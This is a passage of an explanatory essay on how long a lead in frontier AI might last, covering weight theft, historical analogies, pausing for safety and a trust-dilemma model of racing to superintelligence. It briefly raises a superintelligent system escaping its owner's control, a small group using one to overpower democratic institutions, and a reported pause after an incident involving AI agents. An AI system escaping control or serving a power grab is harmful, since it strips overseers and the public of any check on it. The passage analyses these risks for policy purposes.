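AI might shorten design but not necessarily building and testing. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on submarine detection tenfold from 2030. The United States would then have the science to find its new Columbia-class submarines long before it finished deploying them, but its planning and purchasing would still follow the old schedule. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig told them that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it.

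Economic gains could also take years. Pruet and colleagues cite an Epoch AI model in which world productivity doubles in three years if human-level AI needs only 2,500 times as much computing as the largest training runs so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment in the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

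Hacking is the main exception, because an attacker can use a new program without building anything. A seven-month lead could therefore be long enough to do serious damage to an enemy's computer networks. It is much less certain that the attacker could also disable a country's nuclear weapons, since the most important systems may not be reachable from outside.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. If they are right, a project could be years ahead in writing software but only months ahead in making weapons.

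### Which past cases resemble AI?

| Factor | Frontier AI | Closest past case | Likely effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Followers publish many of theirs, and leaders reveal which approaches work | The atomic bomb after the Smyth Report | Shorter |
| Cost | Very high for the leader, much lower for a follower matching an older model | Ordinary industrial products | Shorter |
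| Scarce equipment | Advanced chips that China struggles to buy or make | Jet engines and chipmaking machines | Longer |
| Copying | A thief who takes a model's trained parameters has the whole model | None | Much shorter |
| Rivals' earlier work | Several rivals have similar programmes | Satellites and intercontinental missiles | Shorter |
| Help with its own development | AI does a growing share of AI research | None | Unknown |

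The race to build a new kind of AI model most resembles the race to launch a satellite, because rivals already have most of what they need. If chips become the main obstacle, jet engines are a better comparison, and China took decades to match those. The United States tried and failed to corner uranium, which is a reason not to rely too much on controlling scarce supplies.

Theft could end an AI lead faster than any of the historical leads ended. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a bomb design, but the Soviets still had to make the plutonium. Someone who stole an AI model would need only enough chips to run it. Improving it would take longer, because the thief would lack the leader's experience with the code. Openness can also shorten a lead. Bostrom has argued that publishing source code and scientific results could tighten competition.

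### Spending a lead on safety

A leader could also use its lead to slow down and make its AI safer. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that every month of lead would help, because a tight race is the most dangerous situation. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

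A company with a seven-month lead could stop work for seven months before its rival caught up. If both worked ten times as fast, it could stop for only three weeks. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in 2026 after a security incident involving its AI agents. A full pause of that length would use up two-thirds of a three-week lead.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between countries to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at almost every mental task, would leave no such margin. If the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, they say a country about to lose has good reason to attack the leader's data centres or steal its work first. Good security makes theft harder but an attack more likely. The rival might hold back if it thought it could still win,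 but only in a race so close that neither side could safely pause.

They add that a system able to defeat the strongest armed forces would also be extremely dangerous to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people who controlled it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

Pruet and colleagues argue that the fear of attack depends on how AI improves. If its benefits arrive gradually, the weaker country loses more by attacking than by waiting, but if they arrive abruptly, attacking early becomes more attractive. Katzke and Futerman's argument also depends on this distinction. It applies only if superintelligence would be decisive, which they think requires a sudden jump, because rivals could see gradual progress coming and respond.

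Katzke and Futerman describe the choice of whether to race as a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their example, each gets 10 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, it gets an average of 10*p* points by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than 1/9.

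The result depends heavily on assigning only 2 points to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 8, each country would need to be more than one-third sure that the other would not race before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice. A government that was confident it could control superintelligence might well value racing alone that highly.

Countries would also need a way to check that others were holding back. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. OpenAI's experience suggests the two might not look so different. In August 2026 the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, and the computing power that researchers used for experiments on that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power,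 so inspectors who counted only the chips in use would have seen almost no change.
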